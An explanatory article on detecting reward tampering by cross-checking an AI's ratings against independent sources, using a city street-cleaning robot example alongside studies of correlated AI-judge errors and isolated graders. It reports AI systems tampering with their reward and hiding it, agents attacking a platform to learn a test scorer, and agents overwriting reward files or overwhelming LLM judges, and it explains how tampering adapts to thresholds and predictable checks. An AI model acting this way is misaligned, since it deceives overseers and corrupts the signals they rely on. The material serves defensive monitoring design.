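# Cross-checking an AI's ratings against independent sensors to detect tampering

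## What a second measurement is for

Cross-checking a measurement means measuring the same thing by other means and comparing the results. Engineers do this in aircraft and industrial control systems, where one bad reading can cause an accident. It matters for AI because people act on the ratings that AI systems give, and because AI systems also learn from ratings. In reinforcement learning, a training method, an AI tries out actions and comes to prefer those that earn a higher number, called the reward. When decisions or training depend heavily on one number, anyone or anything able to influence the measuring device can make a bad result look good.

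Suppose a city lets an AI direct the street-cleaning robots on 200 streets. Each day an inspector carries a handheld evaluator from street to street. The device photographs each street, scores the images with its own model and produces a rating from 0 to 100, where 100 is spotless. That rating is the cleaning AI's reward, which makes it the *primary monitor*, the measurement normally used to make decisions or reward an AI. Fixed cameras on the same streets provide images for another score. The city uses this *second source*, a separate measurement of the same outcome, to check the handheld ratings.

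The two scores will rarely match exactly, since the light changes and parked cars get in the way. Before the city can treat a mismatch as suspicious, it has to know how far honest scores normally differ. It learns this in a *trusted period*, when it can rule out tampering. For each street it computes the *residual*, r = h − e, where h is the handheld rating and e is the rating expected from the camera score. In the trusted period the residuals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 points, so a handheld rating of 78 is not unusual when the expected rating is 74. Control engineers often take their expected reading from a mathematical model instead. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the output predicted by a model of the machine from the output the sensors report.

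The city must also choose how large a residual sets off an alarm. If the threshold is +10 points (two standard deviations) and the residuals follow a bell curve, four or five of the 200 streets will set off *false alarms* on a typical day when nothing is wrong. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but produces more *misses*, cases in which something is wrong and no alarm goes off.

### One dirty street, three wrong ratings

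One morning when a street is dirty, the city expects a handheld rating of 50 based on the camera score, but the handheld rating is 90. The residual of +40 is eight standard deviations, too large for the usual noise to produce. The city can't tell from the residual alone what went wrong.

The device may be broken. Perhaps water got into the lens, and every photograph is a pale blur that the scoring model scores as clean asphalt. This is a *fault*, an unintended error in a measurement. Computer engineers often use the word more broadly. In *Principles of Computer System Design*, Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) use "fault" for the underlying flaw, such as a weak spot in a tyre, whether or not it ever does harm, and "error" for the wrong value that results. The narrower sense is enough for checking ratings.

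The device may also be working while somebody or something alters its data. For example, the evaluator sent 50, but the city's database holds 90. This is *tampering*, which means changing a measurement, or the information it is based on, so that the outcome looks better than it is. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the program that computes a reward from tampering with the information that reaches the program. A robot tampers with the information if it puts a picture in front of the camera, or spreads a clean mat over the litter just before the inspector arrives. Tampering doesn't require malice. An AI that learns by trial and error can cover litter with a mat by accident, then keep doing it because the rating went up.

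A rating can also mislead when the device and the data are both in order. Suppose the inspector always stands at the same corner, from which the evaluator sees only the first 20 metres of a 100-metre street. The robots clean those 20 metres and leave the other 80. Every photograph and every score is accurate, but the rating measures the cleanliness of only the first 20 metres.

A badly chosen measure like this can look excellent for a long time. While the robots cleaned whole streets, the corner was a fair sample of the rest, and the residuals stayed near zero. The corner stopped being a fair sample once the AI began to work on the rating itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its designer notices that cleaning is more successful when the robot uses more bleach, and so rewards it for using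 bleach. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) makes the idea precise with the example of a robot that cleans a three-room house. The reward counts only the attic, so cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0. The owner actually values the attic at 1 and the other two rooms together at 2. In this small setting, a measure can mislead in this way exactly when it ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true values. The 20 metres at the corner of the street and the 80 metres beyond it are such a pair.

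The mat and the corner are easy to confuse because in both cases the evaluator sees a clean surface while the street is dirty. One test, close to the definition that Everitt and colleagues use, is whether a change in the dirt would still change the rating as it should. The mat is tampering by this test, because litter within the frame used to lower the rating and no longer does once it is covered. The corner is not, because litter beyond the frame never lowered the rating and the robots did nothing to change that. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the input as one kind of reward gaming, but it matters for what the city does next.

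A broken lens needs repair, but if the city repairs the lens while somebody is editing the database, the ratings stay wrong and the city believes it has solved the problem. If an inspector always stands at the same corner, securing the database doesn't help, and the city has to change the measure. Xue and colleagues make this point about control systems, where treating an attack as a fault, or a fault as an attack, can lead to a response that makes the damage worse.

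### Why the first measurement cannot check itself

Studying the handheld ratings more closely would be cheaper than using the cameras, and it works against noise. Averaging 25 days of independent readings reduces the standard deviation from 5 points to 1. But an alteration that adds 40 points every day still adds 40 points to the average. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this difference by writing the observed reward in each state as a function of the true reward, and letting that function differ from state to state. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reward.

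They then prove that no strategy is safe if the corruption function can be anything. Any world with true rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption is changed so that the observed rewards are identical. The robot cannot tell which world it is in, so it behaves the same in both. It cannot rule out, for example, that the reward in the shower is real and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other. Any strategy's worst-case shortfall against the best possible behaviour is at least half that of the worst possible strategy.

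This is a worst-case result, and real corruption is rarely so unrestricted. It does show that solving the problem requires something beyond the readings, either an assumption or further data. The paper considers both, including states that the designers have made safe and a limit on how many of the others are corrupt. For the city, the trusted period serves as the safe states, and the cameras supply the further data. The 2026 text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives similar practical advice. After describing a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task, it recommends logging the real measures of success separately from the reward used in training.

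### Why tampering is harder to catch than a fault

According to *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020), faults follow the laws of physics and depend on the system's physical properties, whereas an intelligent adversary designs an attack and need not follow any pattern of wear. Faults are therefore comparatively easy to plan for, because an engineer can count how often, for example, lenses fail. Water damage to a lens doesn't depend on whether the street is dirty, and faults push ratings down as well as up, whereas tampering raises ratings on the streets where an accurate rating would hurt the score.

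Tampering also happens at the weakest point. Suppose six links connect the street to the reward: the scene, the lens, the scoring model, the upload, the database and the program that computes the reward. If each link fails by chance on one day in 1,000, independently of the others, some link will fail on about one day in 167. The city could tolerate that. But an AI that can write to the database can tamper there without waiting for a chance failure, however reliable the lens is. Amodei and colleagues expect the problem to grow with capability, because a workable hack is more likely to exist when the agent is more complex and has more strategies available. They also point out that the scoring model can be a weak point, because inputs built to mislead a neural network can get a high score from it.

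The hardest part is that tampering can adapt to the check. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) notes that an attacker wants to do harm without being noticed, whereas concealment is not a concern with faults. If the AI learns that the alarm sounds at +10, it can add 8 points to the rating of each dirty street. Given the ordinary scatter of 5 points, about two in three of those ratings would pass. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) warns that an attacker can also imitate one or more innocent breakdowns. Xue and colleagues describe attacks that leave almost no residual. In a replay attack, for instance, the attacker records readings during normal running and plays them back later, so they match the detector's predictions.

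A fault can turn into tampering, too. Suppose the evaluator unintentionally overrates streets in low evening sun, at first affecting clean and dirty streets alike. If the AI then learns to park its robots so that the inspector reaches the dirtiest streets last, it is exploiting the error. The technician who examines the device will find an ordinary fault and may look no further.

### Detecting an error and carrying on despite one

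Redundancy means having more parts or measurements than the job strictly needs. It can keep a system running or detect errors, and people often confuse these two purposes. A spare evaluator in the inspector's van keeps the inspections going when the usual one stops working, but it detects no errors because nobody reads it before then. The cameras detect errors because they score the same streets during the same period and the city compares the results. Saltzer and Kaashoek distinguish error detection, which needs extra information that can verify a value, from error masking, which needs enough additional redundancy to recover an acceptable value and continue.

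With a 90 from the evaluator and a 50 implied by the cameras, the city can detect a conflict but cannot mask it, because the two numbers don't show which is right. Further sources may help if the city has a *voting rule*, which turns several readings into one accepted reading or one alarm. A common rule is to take the middle of three readings. Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, a NASA introduction to the subject, explains that this works when at most one source is faulty, because the middle reading either comes from a good source or lies between two good ones. He also warns that redundancy by itself does not make a system tolerate faults. In flight tests of an experimental F-16 fighter, most of the problems found were in the logic that managed the redundant parts.

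Masking a bad reading can also hide its cause, which matters more for tampering than for faults. If a voting rule discards the handheld 90 every day without reporting it, the accepted ratings are fine, but nobody learns that someone is rewriting the database. Saltzer and Kaashoek advise that any module that masks errors should also report them, because otherwise persistent errors accumulate unnoticed. A tamperer who goes unnoticed may also be getting practice at evading the check.

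The response to an alarm depends on whether the system can safely stop. A *fail-safe* system stops in a safe state after a failure, while a *fail-operational* one keeps working. An aircraft in flight must be fail-operational. The city can probably take the AI off dispatching for a day, though this would leave some litter on the streets.

Extra sources help little if they go wrong together. A *common cause* is one event or weakness that makes several sources wrong at once. Butler's examples include software bugs, manufacturing defects, lightning and a shared power supply. If the evaluator and the cameras use the same scoring model, a flaw in that model will raise both scores and leave the residual near zero. *Coordinated tampering* has the same effect, but deliberately changes several sources so that they still agree. Amodei and colleagues expected a combination of several rewards to be harder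 to hack than one, but noted that some bad behaviour might affect them all in a correlated way. *Environmental goals*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that if designers add a channel that signals interference with the reward, an AI whose powers keep growing will eventually be able to interfere with that channel too. A partial answer is the *spot check*, a second measurement on an unpredictable sample of cases, such as a supervisor's visit to five streets chosen at random.

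### Evidence that AI systems tamper

In 2016 tampering by an AI was mostly a thought experiment; Amodei and colleagues imagined a game-playing agent that interferes with the sensor that counts its score. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early demonstration in a language model. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trained a model on a series of tasks that each left some room for cheating. The early tasks rewarded it for echoing a user's political views. Later ones let it alter a checklist to make unfinished work appear finished. At the end, the model had access to a version of its own code and could edit the part that set its reward. The researchers had never trained it on this last task.

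After training on a series of milder kinds of cheating, the model tampered in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also hid the tampering. A model that had not gone through the series made no attempt in 100,000 trials. Training the flattery out of the model cut the rate substantially but not to zero. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonest behaviour, told the model that it was in training and given it a hidden place to plan. Anthropic made no claim about how its models would behave in realistic conditions. The experiment did show that tampering can emerge from training on milder kinds of cheating.

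The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 occurred without a series of laboratory experiments designed to invite tampering. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI agents undergoing a test seemed to have attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. That finding about motive is a judgement. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, lacked data on some of the relevant activity, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls often unreliable. Still, one would expect agents to show an interest in how the scorer works before they tamper in ways that adapt to the check.

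## Choosing a second source that does not fail with the first

Anything two sources share makes them more likely to fail from the same cause and easier to tamper with together. The city therefore needs a second source that depends on different things than the handheld evaluator does. It can make most of this choice on paper before installing any cameras.

### Listing what the two sources share

The city first lists everything each source needs to give a correct score, including the physical principle, the location, the power supply, the network, the clock, the software and its training data, the staff who handle the device, and every person or program with permission to change its records. For each item that appears on both lists, the city either replaces it for one of the sources or accepts the overlap and records why.

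The table applies this to the evaluator and the cameras. It assumes that the city bought both from one supplier and uses one vision model to score all the images.

| What the source depends on | Handheld evaluator | Fixed cameras | Shared? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical principle | Visible light from the street surface | Visible light from the street surface | Yes | Accept for the daily check, but also weigh the litter that the robots bring back |
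| Place | Street corner, at head height | Lamp post halfway along, 6 metres up | No | Keep the two views apart |
| Power | Battery | Mains | No | Nothing to do |
| Network | City mobile network | City mobile network | Yes | Accept outages, but have each device sign its images digitally |
| Clock | City time server | City time server | Yes | Replace: cameras take the time from satellites |
| Scoring software | Vision model A | Vision model A | Yes | Replace: compare each camera image with one of the same street when clean |
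| Training data | Photographs labelled by one contractor | The same photographs | Yes | The new camera method needs none |
| Staff | Inspector, and a technician from the supplier | The same technician | Yes | Replace: another firm maintains the cameras |
| Permission to change records | Database administrators and the cleaning AI | The same | Yes | Replace: the city auditor stores the camera scores, and the AI has no account there |

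A useful test for anything the two sources share is whether a failure or change in it could raise both ratings together. The city can tolerate a shared network outage, because it delays both scores without raising either. A shared clock is a more serious problem, because whoever controls it can pass off last week's images of a clean street as today's in both sources.

The physical principle is the hardest item to replace. A mat laid over litter hides it from both the evaluator and the cameras, even if their software differs. Weighing the collected litter is a better check here, because a bottle left under a mat is not weighed. A longer list would include the timetable, because a system that knows when it will be measured can behave well only at those times, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

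The rows on software and training data deserve the most attention, because two sources that share a model can agree even when both are wrong. Let q be the true cleanliness of a street, c the error that the shared model makes on both sets of images, and u and v the errors that belong to the evaluator and the cameras alone. Then h = q + c + u and e = q + c + v, so the residual is r = h − e = u − v. The shared error c cancels out, so the residual does not reveal it, even if the model scores shiny wet asphalt as cleaner and adds 20 points to both ratings.

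The trusted period doesn't reveal this. Suppose c has a standard deviation of 6 points, and u and v have 3.5 points each. The residuals then have a standard deviation of 5, which is what the city measured, but each rating is typically off by about 7 points. A city that picks the second source that agrees best with the evaluator may well pick the one that shares most of the evaluator's errors.

Comparing two scores from the same model still catches a wet lens or an edit to one of the records. To find errors that the model makes on both sources, the city needs a measurement that doesn't use the model, such as a supervisor's count of the pieces of litter on a sample of streets.

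### How shared failures change the odds

Reliability engineers often describe common causes with the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a share of each monitor's failures, written β, comes from causes that hit both monitors at once. The remaining failures happen independently. If each monitor fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Suppose the evaluator and the cameras each give a badly wrong score on 1 street in 100. If these failures are independent, both scores are wrong with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. With 200 streets scored daily, that happens on one street about every 50 days. If 10% of the failures are shared, the probability rises to 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, and the city gets two wrong scores for the same street about every five days.

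More than nine-tenths of that figure comes from the shared failures. Adding a third monitor with the same weakness would lower the probability that all of them fail only slightly, from 0.00108 to 0.00100, so removing a common cause can help more than adding another device. The model is crude because it assumes that every common cause affects all the monitors. That is reasonable for a power cut, or for cold that freezes several sensors on one aircraft, but less so for glare that affects only some camera angles.

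Engineers usually estimate β from failure records or from a checklist of shared dependencies. The city cannot estimate it from residuals, because two scores that are wrong by the same amount leave no residual. It needs many visits by a supervisor. In 3,000 visits, it would expect about three joint failures if β is 10%, and probably none if the failures are independent.

For rarer failures, the number of visits needed soon becomes impractical. Butler and Finelli make this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They conclude that, at the very low failure rates such software needs, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently, and that arguments from judgement are too weak to replace experiments.

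### Why tampering needs a cost instead of a probability

The beta-factor model is usable because faults aren't deliberate. In the example, when the evaluator fails, the cameras fail with it about 11% of the time, and the city can expect a similar figure next year if the equipment stays the same. No such figure exists for tampering by an AI or a person who wants the check to pass. A tamperer who can change both scores will make both wrong whenever that is useful, while one who can reach only the evaluator will never change the cameras' score. The city can't estimate a probability from a year without tampering either, since it may be that nobody had yet found the password or had a reason to use it.

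The city can instead estimate how hard it would be to tamper with all the sources. It lists the possible methods and the access, equipment and knowledge each one requires. If two sources have nothing in common, a tamperer needs a separate method for each. If they do have something in common, one method may be enough for both. The level of protection depends on the easiest way to tamper with both sources.

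If one database holds both scores, for example, one password gives access to both. Once the auditor stores the camera scores, the tamperer needs two passwords from two offices. But the robots can still lay mats, which takes no password. Since that is now the easiest way to tamper, a third password would add nothing, and the city would do better to spend its money on weighing litter.

How hard it is to tamper with a source depends on who is tampering. A dishonest inspector can easily photograph the wrong street but may not know how to edit a database, while an AI with wide access to the city's computers may find the database easier. An AI also needs little extra effort to tamper with the records for 200 streets instead of one, because the same password works for all of them.

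When an AI learns by trial and error, cancelling the reward whenever an alarm goes off makes tampering harder to learn. The AI gets no reward for tampering with the evaluator alone, so it has to tamper with both sources at once before it can learn that tampering brings reward. If the AI keeps the reward despite the alarm, it can learn to defeat the evaluator first and the cameras later.

### Separately written programs fail on the same inputs

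Two sources can fail together even if they were developed separately. Software engineers hoped separate development would make failures independent in *N-version programming*, an idea from the late 1970s. Several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other, all the versions run on the same input, and the system accepts the majority's answer. If mistakes occur at random, two teams will rarely make the same one.

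Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, and the researchers used a different set for each so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from every version. They then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

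The individual programs were reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that recalculates the result, gives 127 as the expected number of inputs with joint failures if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence.

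The shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot that the angle at the second point can be 0 or 180 degrees, depending on the order of the points. Programmers at both universities made shared mistakes, and roughly half of the faults found appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which engineers had tested and corrected in an earlier experiment.

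Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing the work inaccurately. The experiment covered only one small program, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works.

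A repeat of the experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the agents the original specification. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. On one million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected.

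Programs often failed on the same inputs even when they were written in different languages or with different companies' tools. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had at least one failure, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common error was again geometrical. The task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

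Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. That helps someone who has to pick programs without knowing which are good. But much of the gain came from the 27 programs that had no failures. Any group with at least two of them gets every answer right, and counting the combinations gives about 10,300 such groups. Voting did not correct the circle error when most of a group shared it, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

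Knight and Leveson drew a practical lesson from how designers of critical hardware work. These designers look for ways that redundant parts could fail together and change the design to remove them. They don't trust separate design to produce diversity by chance. They still miss some shared failures, and Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system. The dependency table is a simple version of the designers' search.

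### AI models share their mistakes

The city might replace the shared vision model with one from another company, but studies of language models suggest that this would help less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, they matched 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

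Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. They also found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure on a similar measure. In its multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

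Other researchers measure correlation directly, on a scale where 0 means errors are unrelated and 1 means they coincide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because everyone tends to be wrong about a surprising event, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

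A correlation translates into an *effective number* of independent judges. If k judges have an average error correlation ρ, that number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6 independent ones.

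All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of nine independent judges. Kohli checked whether the items were hard for every judge and found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

Leading models can make the same errors even when they come from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges which of two responses was better. Ten judges, built from five small, openly available models with two styles of prompt each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were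 equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Errors in a pair of one leading model and one small model correlated at 0.07. A difference in capability seems to have reduced shared errors more than a difference in supplier did, though the experiment doesn't explain why.

The effective number summarises how much independent information the judges provide, but Hossain and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. These studies also concern honest mistakes on text, so they don't show how two vision models would err on photographs of the city's streets, or what a tamperer could do to both. They do give reason to doubt that models are independent just because they have different names. The camera method in the table, which compares each image with one of the clean street, can also err, for example by raising a false alarm when someone repaints a crossing. But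 there is no reason to expect it to repeat the vision model's mistake about wet asphalt.

### Keeping a grader out of an agent's reach

People who build tests for coding agents face a severe form of the city's problem. The grader has to run an agent's program to find out whether it works, so code written by the agent runs close to the files that hold the agent's score. If the agent can write to those files, it can give itself a passing score without producing a working program.

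*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a set of 69 long programming tasks that keep the grader separate from the agent. After each step, a grader in a separate container (an isolated software environment) works on a copy of the agent's files. It discards any finished program the agent left and rebuilds it from the source code. The agent's code then runs under a restricted account that cannot read the expected answers or write to the reward file. The grader also stops all the agent's processes before it computes the reward.

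During development, the researchers attacked their own graders, and several of the attacks succeeded. In one task, a background process overwrote the reward file with a 1, so they moved the score to a channel that the agent can't write to. In another, a fake copy of the testing software marked every test as passed, until the researchers made the grader load its own copy first. A third attack stored the answers to repeated inputs, which made an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for a legitimate solution. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed run.

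In each case the grader had relied on something the agent could influence, such as a file, software or a predictable input, and the fix removed that dependency. The attacks show that these weaknesses were real, but not how often agents would exploit them without encouragement. Other attacks may remain even after the known ones are blocked.

The same work gives a reason not to use an agent's own checks as the second source. When an agent reported that a step was complete and named no shortcoming, the grader still failed the step 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps, so the report carried very little information. According to Zeng and colleagues, one cause is that an agent bases its tests on its own reading of the instructions. If it misreads them, it writes a wrong program and a test that the program passes, even when it is being honest.

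Isolation protects the grader's files and software, but the grader still has to receive the agent's work, which can itself corrupt the grading. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone with messages, calendars and shopping. Their grader compares the agent's actions with a correct sequence. Ordinary code checks details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judges details that can vary, such as the wording of a message.

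In search tasks, the only action that counted was the agent's final message to the user. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code that contained no answer but overwhelmed the judge, which accepted it. In other tasks, the exact checks on several actions would have limited the damage. In search tasks, the result depended almost entirely on the judge, and the agent controlled what the judge read.

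The researchers added a check on the message's style, the same for every task, and saw no further exploitation of this kind. The new check also relies on a language model, so in the terms of the dependency table it changes the question but keeps much the same instrument. It worked because a message full of code fails the style check even when it makes the content check unreliable. An agent that learned to write fluent nonsense might still pass both checks.

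The final version of the grader agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 test runs, while a language model judging everything alone agreed on 72%. This is good evidence for combining exact checks with judgement. It is weaker evidence that the grader resists tampering, because an agent in training searches for the cases that a fixed set of test runs may not contain.

### When a different source measures something else

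Sources further down the table differ more from the first source, which also makes them more likely to measure something else. The weight of collected litter depends on neither light nor vision models, but it records what the robots removed, while the rating describes what is left on the street. If nobody dropped anything, a street can be spotless even though the robots collected nothing. Weight also depends on the type of litter, since wet leaves weigh more than crisp packets.

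Suppose the residuals against the litter weight have a standard deviation of 15 points, compared with 5 for the cameras. If the city sets each alarm at two standard deviations, the camera alarm sounds at +10 points and the scale alarm at +30. The cameras are then clearly the better check for an edited record. When somebody adds 20 points to a dirty street's rating in the database, the camera alarm sounds about 98% of the time and the scale alarm about 25%.

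Against a mat, however, the scales do better than the cameras. The cameras flag it no more often than they raise false alarms, while the scales catch it about one day in four. If the daily errors are independent, the scales have a 94% chance of raising an alarm at least once in ten days, though they also have about a 20% chance of doing so on a street with no tampering. An imprecise but separate source can therefore be worth having, provided the city treats its alarm as a reason to look again and doesn't replace the rating with the weight.

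Autumn leaves shift the weights in the same direction for weeks, so averaging doesn't remove the difference. The city can reduce the problem by learning the normal residual for each season, but this requires a longer trusted period.

The evidence on AI judges is similarly mixed. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On one set of questions, a vote of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On another set, about the safety of responses, the mixed group was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three models. Because greater independence does not always make a vote more accurate, the city would have to test a proposed second source against known cases.

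Code graders have measured the wrong thing before. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier review of SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, in which human reviewers flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks for tests that might reject a valid solution. A second source with that fault would wrongly flag honest agents for tampering. To avoid it, Zeng and colleagues derived both the agent's instructions and the grader's tests from the same published material, such as a programming language's official specification, and kept the grader's tests and software separate from the agent.

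This suggests that the city's two sources should share one written definition of a clean street but keep their devices, software, staff and records separate. The definition should cover the street's full length and state whether leaves count. Any error in it will affect both sources. In the programs that Ron and colleagues studied, some versions failed on borderline cases because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. The city therefore has to check the definition another way, for instance by asking residents to rate a few streets without seeing either score.

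## Deciding when and where to take the second measurement

The cameras score all 200 streets every day, but a mat laid over litter hides it from them as well as it does from the handheld evaluator. A supervisor can lift the mat but costs much more. If one supervisor can visit ten streets a day, checking every street daily would take 20 supervisors. If the city can afford only two, it has to decide which 20 streets they visit each day and who can find out beforehand.

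### Continuous, scheduled and random checks

| Check | Cost | Coverage | What the cleaning AI can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cameras, running all day | High to install, little per reading | All 200 streets every day, but only what each camera can see | Where each camera is and what it can see |
| Visits on a fixed rota | Two supervisors | Every street once every ten days | The day of each visit |
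| Visits to 20 streets drawn at random each day | Two supervisors | A tenth of the streets each day | Only that each street has a 10% chance |

The rota is the better use of the supervisors for catching faults. If a camera slips on its lamp post, a supervisor following the rota will notice within ten days. With random visits, a given street has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of going ten days without one.

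The rota is much worse at detecting tampering. An AI that knows the schedule can have a street properly cleaned every tenth day and lay mats on the other nine. The street is then clean at every visit, so the city concludes that the handheld ratings are accurate.

This can happen even if the AI doesn't understand what a visit is. Suppose the city cancels the reward whenever a supervisor finds a mat. An AI that learns by trial and error will find that mats earn nothing on the tenth day and a high reward on the other nine, so the city has in effect trained it to use mats on the days when nobody is checking.

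Keeping the date secret doesn't help if something else reveals the visit. The AI may be able to read the staff calendar or follow the supervisors' van on the city's vehicle tracker. In the coding tests that Zeng and colleagues attacked, the giveaway was the grader's repeated inputs.

Cameras that run all day still miss some places, such as the far side of a row of parked vans. An AI that can work out what each camera sees can push the litter into those places. Random visits are therefore still useful on streets with cameras, provided the supervisors walk the whole street.

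### What 20 random visits can find

Suppose 10 of the 200 streets have inflated ratings and the city draws 20 streets at random. The first street drawn has an accurate rating with probability 190/200. If it does, the next has one with probability 189/199, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives the chance that the supervisors visit no inflated street:

(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (171/181) ≈ 0.34.

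The chance of visiting at least one inflated street is therefore 66%. If the city makes a fresh draw every day, the chance of missing all of them for five days is 0.34⁵, or about 0.45%, so the supervisors have about a 99.5% chance of visiting at least one in that time. This holds even if the AI picks ten different streets to inflate each morning, as long as it cannot see the draw.

The calculation assumes that every visit to a street with an inflated rating reveals the inflation, and that the draw stays secret until the visit. The next table gives the chance of discovering at least one inflated rating when one of these assumptions fails.

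| Situation | One day | Five days |
|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 66% | 99.5% |
| Each visit to an inflated street has an even chance of revealing it | 40% | 93% |
| The AI learns the draw in advance on three of the five days | 0% or 66%, depending on the day | 88% |
| The supervisors visit the same 20 streets every day | 66% | 66% at most |
| The AI always learns the draw in advance | 0% | 0% |

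The second row is fairly reassuring, but only on the assumption that each visit is a separate chance to notice. If the supervisors never lift mats, they will miss every mat no matter how often they visit. This is the same problem as a dependency that two sources share, so the supervisors should bring a different instrument as well as come from a different office.

The addresses are easier to keep secret if the city draws them after the inspector has filed the day's ratings. There is no list to leak until then, and nobody can lower an inflated rating once it is filed to match what the supervisor will find. The AI could still send a robot to clean the street before the supervisor arrives, so the visits have to follow quickly, and each supervisor should receive only one address at a time. Quick visits also keep accurate morning ratings from looking too high, since people drop litter all afternoon.

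A city that wants every street visited might draw streets without repeats, so that the supervisors reach all 200 in ten days in a random order. If the same ten streets' ratings stay inflated, the supervisors have a 99.9% chance of reaching one of them within five days, slightly better than with fresh draws. But a street they have just visited won't be checked again until the round ends, and by the tenth day anyone who has kept a list knows which 20 remain. Fresh draws avoid this because a street visited yesterday is as likely as any other to be drawn today.

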